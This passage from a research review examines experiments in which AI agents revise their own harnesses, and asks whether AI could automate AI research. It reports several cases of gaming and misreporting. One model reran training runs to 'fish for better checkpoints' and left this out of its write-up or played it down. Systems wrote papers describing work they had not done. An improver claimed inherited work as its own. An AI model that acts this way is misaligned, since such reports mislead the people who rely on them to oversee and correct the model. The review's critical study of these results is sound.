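The scorer can matter just as much. In the trading experiment by Lin, Liu and colleagues, agents produced some candidate revisions with substantial gains on held-out episodes, but the revisions that the methods selected consistently gained less. A better scorer would have improved the results even if the agents had written the same revisions. Part of the gap may reflect lucky scores, if the best candidates were identified only by how they did on those same episodes.

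Researchers can measure the agent's own contribution by having a fixed improver propose the changes while keeping the search, scorer and budget the same. The Darwin Gödel Machine still achieved around three fifths of its full gain with a fixed improver.

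## Whether gains transfer to new tasks and compound over rounds

A real gain may be limited to the kind of task the agent practised on. It may also come from an improver that never gets better at making improvements. Whether gains transfer and whether they compound are separate questions, and researchers have far more evidence on transfer.

### Five levels of unfamiliarity

SelfImprove-Bench measures transfer with six games, because software can generate new instances of a game and adjust their difficulty. Xu and colleagues sorted the games by the ability they mainly require:

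- *Planning:* In Farm, the agent buys seed, plants it and sells the crops within a set number of days. In Combat, it plays cards through a series of fights and spends gold in shops between them.
- *Reasoning:* In Hero, the agent works out hidden rules from demonstrations. Sweepmine is a version of Minesweeper.
- *Exploration:* In MC, the agent collects resources in a browser version of Minecraft. In Astray, it steers a ball through a maze.

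The experiment compared three methods. ACE only adds advice to a playbook; AHE revises prompts, tools and control code; and HyperAgents can rewrite any of its code, including the code that makes the improvements. Each agent practised on one game and was then tested at five levels, from G0 to G4.

| Level | Test tasks | Pairings of method and game that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | Instances the agent has already played | 10 of 18 |
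| G1 | New instances at the practice difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | The other game of the same kind | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game of a different kind | 5 of 8 (HyperAgents only) |

If each pairing were equally likely to improve or get worse, 16 or more of the 18 would improve less than once in a thousand times. The pairings share test tasks, so this figure overstates the certainty, but pairings clearly do usually improve on new instances. On a different game (G3), nine pairings improved, seven got worse and two stayed the same, which could easily happen by chance. All three methods improved at Sweepmine after practising on Hero, but got slightly worse at Hero after practising on Sweepmine.

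Agents did worse on familiar instances (G0) than on new ones (G1). Eight of the 18 pairings declined at G0, four of them with ACE. ACE's score on Sweepmine fell from 0.239 to 0.193 on instances it had already played but rose from 0.134 to 0.316 on new ones. The two tests cover different stretches of the run. G1 compares the first agent with the last. G0 compares the agent just before it first played an instance with the agent a set number of games later, so the earlier agent may already have been revised many times. A decline at G0 therefore means that the revisions in between did harm or that the agent was unlucky.

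The next table gives scores before and after revision. Scores can exceed 1 on Farm and Combat because the reference plans come from a search program that does not always find the best plan.

| Game | ACE: new | AHE: new | HyperAgents: new | ACE: harder | AHE: harder | HyperAgents: harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 0.997 → 1.145 | 1.105 → 1.080 | 1.048 → 1.179 | 0.784 → 0.859 | 1.073 → 1.069 | 0.857 → 0.942 |
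| Combat | 0.533 → 0.592 | 0.674 → 1.427 | 0.597 → 1.433 | 0.227 → 0.385 | 0.301 → 1.196 | 0.233 → 1.314 |
| Sweepmine | 0.134 → 0.316 | 0.150 → 0.436 | 0.086 → 0.205 | 0.043 → 0.234 | 0.107 → 0.350 | 0.014 → 0.117 |
| Hero | 0.094 → 0.154 | 0.097 → 0.526 | 0.100 → 0.085 | 0.017 → 0.124 | 0.054 → 0.257 | 0.026 → 0.082 |
| MC | 0.000 → 0.020 | 0.505 → 0.720 | 0.050 → 0.220 | 0.000 → 0.350 | 1.000 → 0.600 | 0.000 → 0.400 |
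| Astray | 0.400 → 0.420 | 0.400 → 0.440 | 0.400 → 0.520 | 0.222 → 0.211 | 0.222 → 0.378 | 0.244 → 0.222 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise that rankings reverse on harder tasks. On Farm, HyperAgents finished ahead of AHE on new instances and behind it on harder ones. This is weak evidence about the revisions, because AHE's agent started at 1.073 on the harder instances and ended at 1.069, while HyperAgents improved from a much lower start. On Astray, the reversal was in the gains. HyperAgents improved most on new instances but got worse on harder ones, where AHE improved most. But MC and Astray have only five test tasks each, so a single task can decide the order.

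### Why the Combat gains carried over

Combat has by far the largest gains. Nothing in the game is random, and the agent can see which cards it will draw and what each enemy will do, so a program can compare complete plans for a fight and pick the one that leaves the player with the most health. AHE and HyperAgents both wrote such a solver, which seems to explain the large gains. Because a solver works on any fight, it would also explain why both methods gained so much on harder instances. ACE could save only the advice to compare plans by remaining health, and it gained 0.059 on new instances. Xu and colleagues classed about 92% of the changes that AHE kept as specific to one game, but a change that is useless in other games can still work on new instances of the same game, as the solvers do.

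HyperAgents also scored higher after more varied practice. After practising on different Combat instances, it scored 1.433 on new instances and 1.314 on harder ones, compared with 0.772 and 0.507 after practising on a single instance. Making the practice harder did not help, as agents that practised on mixed or increasing difficulty scored 1.195 and 1.080 respectively on the harder instances.

On new instances at the practice difficulty, a revised agent beat the general-purpose coding agents Codex, Claude Code and DeepSeek Harness on five of the six games. Claude Code came first on the sixth, MC. These results partly answer the objection that self-revision only brings a bare agent up to the level of a good existing harness. DeepSeek Harness scored 0.751 on Combat, and only about 0.15 of HyperAgents' 0.84 gain was needed to match it. However, the general-purpose agents had not practiced on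 the games, so the comparison does not show what they would have learned from practice.

### Limiting how closely a harness fits its practice tasks

Transfer was also limited in professional work. In the *RRSI* experiments, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 practised on 120 legal tasks from the benchmark Harvey LAB, then attempted 40 other Harvey LAB tasks and three benchmarks of other office work. Four of the five methods lost most or all of their gains when the agents moved to the other benchmarks.

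| Method | Practice tasks | New tasks, same benchmark | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Four of the five methods learned almost nothing that was useful outside the original benchmark. The usual held-out test would have missed this, because all five methods look equally good on new tasks from the same benchmark.

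The first R in RRSI stands for "regularized", a machine-learning term for limiting how closely a system can fit its practice data. The improver may still edit any part of the harness, but the method restricts how it searches:

1. Each proposal may contain only a limited number of edits, and the limit falls during the run. Later results then show more clearly which edit helped.
2. The improver sees a record of earlier edits, including the failures, so that it does not keep trying the same idea.
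3. Before any test, a critic (another call to the model) rejects changes that contain task names, answers or other details of the practice benchmark.
4. A new harness $H'$ must satisfy $\hat{S}(H') \geq S^* - \delta$, where $\hat{S}$ is its measured score, $S^*$ the best score so far and $\delta$ the usual variation between repeated tests of the unrevised harness. This prevents a series of small losses that each look like noise.
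5. If the score rises by more than $\delta$, the rise must also justify any extra tokens: $\Delta C \leq \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta S$. Here $\Delta C$ is the relative increase in tokens, $\Delta S$ is the gain in score, and the two constants set the exchange rate.
6. The software lists parts of the harness that have not helped recently, and the improver can delete them.

Without these rules, the same search reached 92.8 on the practice tasks but only 40.3 on the other benchmarks. The resulting agent used 3.80 million tokens per attempt, compared with 2.42 million for RRSI's agent and 1.56 million for the unrevised one. RRSI's extra computation may explain part of its advantage over the unrevised agent.

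Language models graded much of the office work, so a harness might have learned to write in ways that such graders score highly. But RRSI also gained 4.3 points on an unfamiliar benchmark of engineering tasks, which simulators graded. In coding, practice on Terminal-Bench raised the score on SWE-bench Verified by 1.8 points. Zhang, Li and Wang report less encouraging results. On their streams of software and terminal tasks, RRSI scored below a method that rewrites a single note in all four settings.

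### What a rising curve cannot show

Gains compound if a later improver produces larger gains than an earlier one when both start from the same agent and have the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this comparison a swap test. But they call a single positive result an "improver gain" and reserve "compounding" for a series of swap tests in which the advantage keeps growing. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly distinguishes reaching ever deeper achievements by building on earlier products from producing a successor that makes the next improvement with less work.

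A rising score curve doesn't show whether an agent has become better at improving itself. Suppose an agent solves 50% of its tasks at first, 70% after one round of revision and 80% after two. An improver that never changed could produce this curve by repairing one fault after another. The smaller second gain doesn't rule out compounding either, because the second round started from a better agent, whose remaining faults were probably harder to repair. A fair comparison would be a swap test, in which the second improver is given the original agent. If it raised that agent's score to 78%, where the first improver had reached 70%, that would show the improver had become better even though the curve flattened. An accelerating curve would also be inconclusive, because one repair, such as fixing a crash, can make several others possible.

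*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a swap test of this kind. After a first period of revision, the experiment split into two branches with the same improved system and the same budget. The original improver revised the system in one branch, and an improver that had itself been revised did so in the other. The original improver added an average of 4.9 points across four benchmarks, and the revised one added 7.2. The advantage ranged from 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench to 3.3 on AIME, a mathematics competition. Scores still levelled off with the revised improver, but later and at a higher level. This is direct evidence of a better improver, although it comes from one system and one budget. In the hyperagent experiments, evolved improvers also beat the original one when both started from the same agent, but mostly on a task where that agent failed because of its output format.

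### A test on one game

Xu and colleagues ran a less direct test on Combat. They applied HyperAgents' method to DeepSeek Harness, explicitly allowed the improver to change itself, and compared the result with a run in which the improver could not change itself. The table gives scores on new instances at the same difficulty as the practice ones.

| Configuration | Score | Changes kept | Share that altered the improver |
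|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness, unrevised | 0.751 | – | – |
| Revised with DeepSeek, fixed improver | 1.207 | 27 | 0% |
| Revised with DeepSeek, editable improver | 1.326 | 37 | 40.5% |
| Revised with GPT-5.6 Sol, editable improver | 1.274 | 44 | 20.5% |
| Revised with Claude Opus 5.5, editable improver | 0.941 | 31 | 45.2% |
| HyperAgents, from the main experiment | 1.433 | 80 | 0% |

With DeepSeek, the full gain was 1.326 − 0.751 = 0.575. The fixed improver achieved 0.456 of this, so letting the improver change added 0.119:

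$$\frac{1.326 - 1.207}{1.326 - 0.751} = \frac{0.119}{0.575} \approx 0.21$$

About a fifth of the gain depended on the editable improver, compared with around two fifths in the Darwin Gödel Machine and half in the hyperagents' robotics task.

Even the figure of a fifth is uncertain, because Xu and colleagues report one score per configuration, without the number of runs or a margin of error. A second run of each configuration could easily double the difference of 0.119 or remove it. HyperAgents' score on the same test fell by 0.101, from 1.433 to 1.332, when only the difficulty of its practice games changed. The fixed improver also proposed fewer changes, 85 compared with 127, which may explain the difference.

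This test shows whether an editable improver helped over a whole run. Because it isn't a swap test, it doesn't show whether the improver at the end was better than the one at the start.

### Whether agents change their improver without being told to

HyperAgents from the main experiment had the highest Combat score in the table, though it kept no changes to its improver, which it was free to edit. The agents using Opus 5.5 had the largest share of improver changes and the lowest score of any revised agent. The table shows that an agent can gain a great deal without recursion and that many edits to an improver don't guarantee a good result. It does not show that editing the improver does harm, because models and starting harnesses differ between these rows.

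Explicit permission probably explains much of why the variants changed their improver and the agents in the main experiment did not. An agent prompted to modify itself will likely work on whatever the prompt and feedback draw its attention to. The feedback after each game showed moves and scores, which point to faults in play but rarely to faults in the method of revision. The variants also started from a finished harness, so they may have had less to repair outside the improver.

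The original hyperagent experiments are an exception to this pattern. Zhang and colleagues also asked the agents only to change any part of the code, but over 100 rounds the agents added score tracking and a memory to their improvement procedure. Agents may be more likely to make such changes when runs are longer or when they know how many rounds remain. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would start revising itself without being told to improve something.

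### Passing on the history of edits

An improver can also get better if it has a record of what it has already tried. A harness contains the results of past edits but not the reasons for them. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) kept such a record in a separate file and passed it on when the agent moved to a new benchmark or a new base model. Each entry names a suspected cause of failure and lists the edits made to fix it. For each edit, the entry gives the reason, the tasks the improver expected to fix, the result, and the benchmark and model in use.

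The experiment compared four ways of continuing. One started again from the original harness. The other three inherited the same revised harness, one with no memory, one with only the list of causes, and one with the full memory. Every run had ten rounds, with five proposed changes in each.

An inherited harness was sometimes a disadvantage. In one text-classification test, the revised harness scored 72.92 on the new benchmark, below the original harness's 75.72. Further revision without the memory raised its score to 74.12, still below the 75.92 from starting again. With the full memory, it reached 77.92. In all four fields tested, harnesses revised around Claude Opus 5.5 scored below the original ones when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced that model. Revision with the full memory gave the highest final score in each field and in all six moves to a new benchmark. Revision with only the list of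 causes gave mixed results.

The memory helped the improver adapt an inherited check that prevented the agent from declaring a task finished too early. Some tasks on the new benchmark required the best possible solution, so the check had to cover that too. With the memory, the improver kept the check and extended it. Without it, the improver tightened the check, twice had to repair the deadlocks this caused, and recorded the inherited check as its own work from the first round.

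Most of these comparisons had one run per condition, but Yu and colleagues repeated the whole coding procedure ten times. Starting from an average of 18.36, agents reached 19.33 without the memory and 21.70 with it. The memory helped in nine of the ten pairs, with an average advantage of 2.36 points (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 3.68), which makes this one of the better-established results in the field.

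This result is also close to evidence of compounding. Two improvers started from the same harness with the same number of rounds and proposals, and the one with a record of earlier work gained more than three times as much. But the runs with memory also kept recording new attempts in the second stage, so some of the advantage may come from keeping notes rather than from the inherited experience. A run that kept notes but began the second stage with an empty memory would separate the two effects.

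Yu and colleagues also followed one harness through four generations of Gemini models. The table gives success rates on held-out terminal tasks. The first generation had no earlier model to inherit from, so its last figure shows only the effect of keeping a memory.

| Base model | Original harness | Revised from scratch | Inherited and revised further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 21.4 | 22.4 |
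| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2 | 73.3 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2 | 88.9 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7 | 95.6 | 94.8 |

Inheritance helped in two of the three later generations. Changing the base model had a much larger effect, at least at first. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with 3.5 Flash added 52 points under the original harness, whereas revision never added more than seven.

### Must a fixed model's gains level off?

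If the base model matters that much, there may be a limit to how much an agent can improve by revising the harness around a fixed model. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) try to derive such a limit in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, and call their result the Stationarity Dichotomy.

Their starting point is a quality score $V$ between 0 and 1. Suppose round $t$ of revision raises the expected quality by at least $\eta_t$, which is always positive. If the first draft $z_0$ has quality $V(z_0)$, all the gains together have to fit into the room that is left:

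$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \leq 1 - V(z_0)$$

An agent that starts at 0.4 on a scale capped at 1 can gain at most 0.6, so no more than 60 rounds can each add 0.01 or more. The gains must eventually shrink towards zero. Under the other half of the dichotomy, quality rises without limit if the set of changes the agent can make keeps growing by enough to hold every gain above some fixed minimum.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then apply this to an agent with fixed weights $W$. They assume that rewriting the harness can extend what the agent can reach, but that no harness the model could build can raise its quality above a maximum, $V^*(W)$. Under these assumptions, the agent must level off at or below $V^*(W)$, and only a change to the model can raise this ceiling. Because a growing harness could still have unexpected effects before the agent levels off, they want safety auditors to monitor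 changes to the harness as well as to the model.

The arithmetic is correct, but the second half of the dichotomy can never apply to the score in the first, because no agent can keep its gains above a fixed minimum on a score capped at 1. Gains on such a score shrink toward zero whether or not the agent is becoming more capable. For example, an agent might progress from hour-long jobs to week-long jobs while its score on a set of ten-minute jobs stays at 100%. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that a truly open-ended goal would not have a fixed maximum. The dichotomy is informative only for measures without a maximum, and benchmark success rates have one.

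The conclusion about fixed models depends almost entirely on the second assumption. Weights plausibly impose some limit, since GPT-3.5 could not even maintain the improver in the STOP experiments. But writing the ceiling as $V^*(W)$ makes it depend on the weights alone. The same model wrote much better tools for the Amazon warehouse once it had records of real queries, so what an agent can reach also depends on the information available to it.

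The argument also doesn't establish when an agent's improvement will level off. Gains of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16 double every round but add up to only 0.31, so an agent could accelerate for some time first.

In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions of learning theory, an agent keeps its general guarantee of being able to learn from examples only if the complexity of what it can turn into stays bounded. Without a bound, changes that look worthwhile can make a learnable task unlearnable. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data and keeps complexity below a cap. RRSI's limits on edits and tokens are a rough practical counterpart to that cap.

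Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' own data show a levelling off but do not establish its cause. In one experiment, Claude models had four rounds to repair each of 55 software faults. Over the three rounds after the first, Sonnet's best score rose by an average of 0.156, then 0.068, then 0.029. Solved tasks count as zero gain in later rounds, and the unsolved ones are harder, so the average gain would shrink even without a limit on improvement. The agents also revised only their answer to each task inside an unchanging harness, so the experiment tested retrying rather than self-revision. In a second study, of 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of changed code fell from one saved version to the next. The decline was much the same in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so ordinary editing habits could explain it.

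They propose a better experiment, which they have not run. It would keep the model fixed and compare four harnesses: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write tools and keep them for later rounds. Researchers would measure, for each harness, the share of tasks that at least one of many attempts solves. If a richer harness only helps the agent find the same solutions sooner, that share should end up the same. If it lets the agent solve tasks it otherwise couldn't, the share should level off higher, and with saved tools it could keep rising during the run.

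Wang, Zhu and colleagues report the two closest existing results on whether revising the harness lets agents solve tasks they couldn't solve with the original, and the results conflict. On Terminal-Bench, revising the harness between attempts solved no more tasks than repeated attempts with the original one. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents that could revise their harness scored far higher than agents with a fixed one. That looks more like an ability to solve new tasks, but many more attempts with the fixed harness might have found the same solutions.

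## How far the results bear on AI systems that build their successors

If a fixed base model limits how far an agent can improve, further progress depends on training a better model. An agent that did this would be building its own successor, which involves far more than editing a harness. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists over sixty tasks involved in research at a frontier AI company. Four requirements matter most for judging the harness experiments.

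| Requirement | Do harness experiments test it? |
|---|---|
| Choosing research questions | Partly. The improver decides what to change, but people choose the goal and the tasks. |
| Changing training data and methods | No. The weights stay fixed. |
| Paying for long experiments | Hardly. Trials are cheap, and SICA's whole run of 15 rounds cost about $7,000. |
| Judging results without a ready-made score | Rarely. Most loops keep whatever scores higher on an automatic test. |

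Experiments use a large part of the computing needed to develop a new model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

A few harness experiments used no scores during the revisions. SelfSearch's agents improved somewhat without them, while Zhao and colleagues' agents, which had to notice their own failures, rarely got better at held-out tasks. In both cases, the researchers still used an automatic test afterwards to check whether the agents had improved.

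### Rewriting a training method

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, tested whether agents can improve the way a model learns. They collected ten research projects, each with a starting model and a working method for training or modifying it. One project fine-tunes a language model to write code, and another trains an image generator to make more attractive pictures. Each attempt runs like this:

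1. The agent has four hours on one GPU, the type of chip used for training, to rewrite the project's code. It can try out ideas on a quick, approximate test.
2. The agent hands in only the code. The software then runs it from the beginning for up to twelve hours.
3. An evaluator that the agent could not access scores the resulting model. The original code gets the same hardware, time limit and evaluation.

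A model that knows nothing about the task scores 0, the original method scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. On most measures, a result $x$ that beats the original result $x_b$ scores

$$s = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{x - x_b}{x^* - x_b}$$

where $x^*$ is the perfect result. In one project, which combines 72 image classifiers into one, the best agent raised accuracy from 0.686 to 0.701 and so scored 0.143.

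Across 290 attempts with six models, the average score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent did worse than the original method or produced no usable model. The scores understate the agents' ability because some perfect results are impossible, such as a language model predicting every next word with certainty.

But a few easy successes also raise the averages. In a project that trains a model to solve board puzzles, five submissions earned a perfect score by generating many boards, labelling the best move at every step and training the model to copy those moves. This works only if a program can already find the best move. The code-writing project is closer to how companies train language models, and only two of its 29 submissions beat the original method, scoring 0.138 and 0.128 on the programming test against the original's 0.127.

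In 141 of the 263 submissions whose changes could be classified, the agent left the way the model learns unchanged and altered only settings such as the length of training or the learning rate. The other 122 altered the training data, the learning signal, the quantity that training minimises or the rule for updating the weights. These scored 0.226 on average and the rest 0.126, partly because stronger models made such changes more often. When Chi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning itself rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents can evidently do more of this work than they attempt by default, so a better harness might help here too, but the benchmark didn't test that. It also stopped after one step and didn't use any improved method to train the agent for a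 second round.

### A loop that trains a model

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, ran a loop at Amazon that changed a model's training over several rounds. The model was a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron with 30 billion weights. The loop handled only post-training, the further training that a model receives after it has learned from a large body of general text. The aim was a high score in a public NVIDIA competition on reasoning puzzles. In each round:

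1. Eight copies of a coding agent start from the same training code, which people had written and checked. One copy repeats the baseline to show how much results vary by chance, and each of the others explores a different kind of change.
2. The agents run the training, test the resulting models and report what they found.
3. Further agents compare the reports with the competition's public leaderboard and rewrite the search plan for the next round. They cannot alter the basic rules that people set for them.

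| Round | Score on the internal test | Score on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the loop's entry ranked eighth among roughly 4,000. This is good evidence that agents can run a demanding training project with little help once people have built the software for it.

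In round 3, the agents raised the internal score to a record, partly by training the model on equation puzzles, its weakest type, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The plan for round 4 therefore called for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Human-written rules already gave the leaderboard priority and required the planning agent to watch the gap between the two scores, although Shi and colleagues describe the shift as a discovery about which evidence to trust. The agents could recognise that the internal score was misleading because they had a better score to compare it with.

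The leaderboard also guided the search in every round, so 0.86 is not a clean held-out result, and the team ran the campaign only once. The loop also did not build successors in the recursive sense. Every round started from the same human-written code, and earlier findings carried over only as instructions in the plan. The newly trained model solved puzzles but did not take over the research.

A better harness can determine whether a training loop works at all. An earlier design, in which agents with specialised roles built on each other's intermediate results, failed because unintended differences accumulated along with the intended ones. In this case, though, people redesigned the harness.

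### Research without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models take on. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike those it was built for. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their findings.

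Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw. It had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and GPU credit. Both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They repaired GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, and people had to fix only one fault in OpenClaw. Their first ideas resembled the authors' own early ones, but the agents gave up these ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and then wrote papers about the negative results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

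The agents also made poor use of criticism. In fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a better design, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in the harness Codex. This agent found a real dataset, but it spent its whole budget in just over two days and otherwise failed in similar ways. Two projects are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team released the reviews so that other experts can check the verdicts.

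After some pilot runs, the team asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to revise the harness to keep the agents from repeating their mistakes. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems. This was one informal attempt, but it applied the harness experiments' method to a job where a trial takes days and no automatic test grades the result.

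### Rediscovering a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI that does have a score but requires a new idea. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and no internet access to invent a better post-training technique. Their results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

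Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it slowed training. That figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared training runs of similar duration and counted only legitimate improvements. Fable 5's technique achieved no gain.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky result, as when picking the best of twenty equal variants. Fable 5 wrote in its log that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them at all in its own. If nobody had checked the reports, a self-improving system could have adopted a useless method and built on it. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating by their agents, possibly because those agents had no single score to raise, though the models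 also differed.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 probably saw the SDPO paper in training, but they did not match the technique's performance either. Astra reimplemented part of it and achieved the highest score of any model tested. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. The agents therefore had difficulty implementing the idea as well as coming up with it. The test covers a single technique, which may be unusually hard to rediscover. Owen and Bye also expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

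Press reports of two other evaluations describe similar problems. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra wrote the only complete paper, but it was also the judge. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning research tasks in which agents must devise their own experiments and measures.

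### Anthropic's own figures

AI companies can observe this work directly, but they also have an interest in how it looks. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

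None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves improve. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, points out that it is hard to compare AI's contributions with people's and that published reports over-represent successes.

Anthropic's experimental results are more informative. Claude Mythos Preview made the training code for a small model run about 52 times faster, while a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, and Anthropic cautions against expecting a similar one in real training.

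In another project, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a strong one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, so this is one of the strongest results for automated research. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

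Anthropic still sees a large gap in judgement, which includes choosing problems and recognising dead ends. To measure progress, it collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models for a better next step. A Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases. This comparison favours the models because it includes only moments when the researcher was wrong. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

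Faster coding has also made human code review a bottleneck at the company. Anthropic refers here to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about processes in which only some parts get faster. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose agents did 80% of the work of building a model, ten times faster than before. The whole process would run $1/(0.2 + 0.08) \approx 3.6$ times faster. If the other 20% still took as long as before, the process could never run more than five times faster, however fast the agents became. Anthropic's 80% figure is a share of code, which may be a much smaller share of the work.

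### Whether the loop could sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when better models would speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no additional people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same capability. $C$ is the capability of the models, and $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which $A$ improves. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

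$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is an elasticity, the percentage by which the first quantity in the subscript changes when the second rises by 1%. The first term describes how past progress affects the search for further improvements. It is well below 1 in the traditional industries economists have studied, because ideas become harder to find. The second term describes the feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which in turn help find better algorithms. If the first term were 0.4, for instance, the second would have to exceed 0.6.

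The economists measure capability with an index by Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that the condition holds if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Their rough estimate is that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents arrived, so the loop is not yet strong enough, although it appears to be getting stronger. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, and if engineers overestimate that help, as Anthropic suspects its own staff do, the true figure is lower. Companies also publish no data on how much computation they use to run AI systems for research.

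Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than the models' ability to find them. Research could also run short of computing power or data. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that only part of a gain may survive the development of a new model, and that this part speeds up research only after a delay.

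Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making models run more efficiently and in "elicitation" (getting better performance from an existing model). Revising a harness is this kind of work. They expect AI to help less with designing new model architectures, where checking takes a lot of resources. This could produce a spurt of progress that ends when the parts AI has not improved become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. Progress could also remain narrow, with agents getting better at optimising algorithms but not at most other valuable work.

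### How a small loop could feed a large one

A harness can contribute to the next model even if the agent never trains one by itself. People who train models already use agents for much of their work, so a better harness makes those agents more useful and the new model arrives sooner. That model can then do more with the harness and help revise it again. On this view, it matters little that gains from revising the harness level off around a fixed model, since each new model allows further gains. Strong and weak models wrote about equally useful revisions in Lin and colleagues' experiment, but a loop that includes training can work even if each model's revisions are no better than the last model's.

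Anthropic argues that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Even if the models never develop good judgement, each researcher could direct far more experiments than before.

Small tasks with automatic scores have also produced ideas that work in large models. An earlier note by METR (2026) describes the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. One contribution was Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), which was later used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. People designed Muon, but AI agents had also contributed to the contest by April 2026. In a related experiment by Prime Intellect, the agents' winning improvements were mainly changes to the optimizer, so agents can improve how a model learns when they get quick feedback.

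This argument depends on harness improvements carrying over to research, which is largely untested. A harness that helps with spreadsheets or card games may do nothing for research. Anthropic's figures mostly compare newer models with older ones, so they do not show how much of the help comes from the harness.

### Why cheap scoring may be the limit

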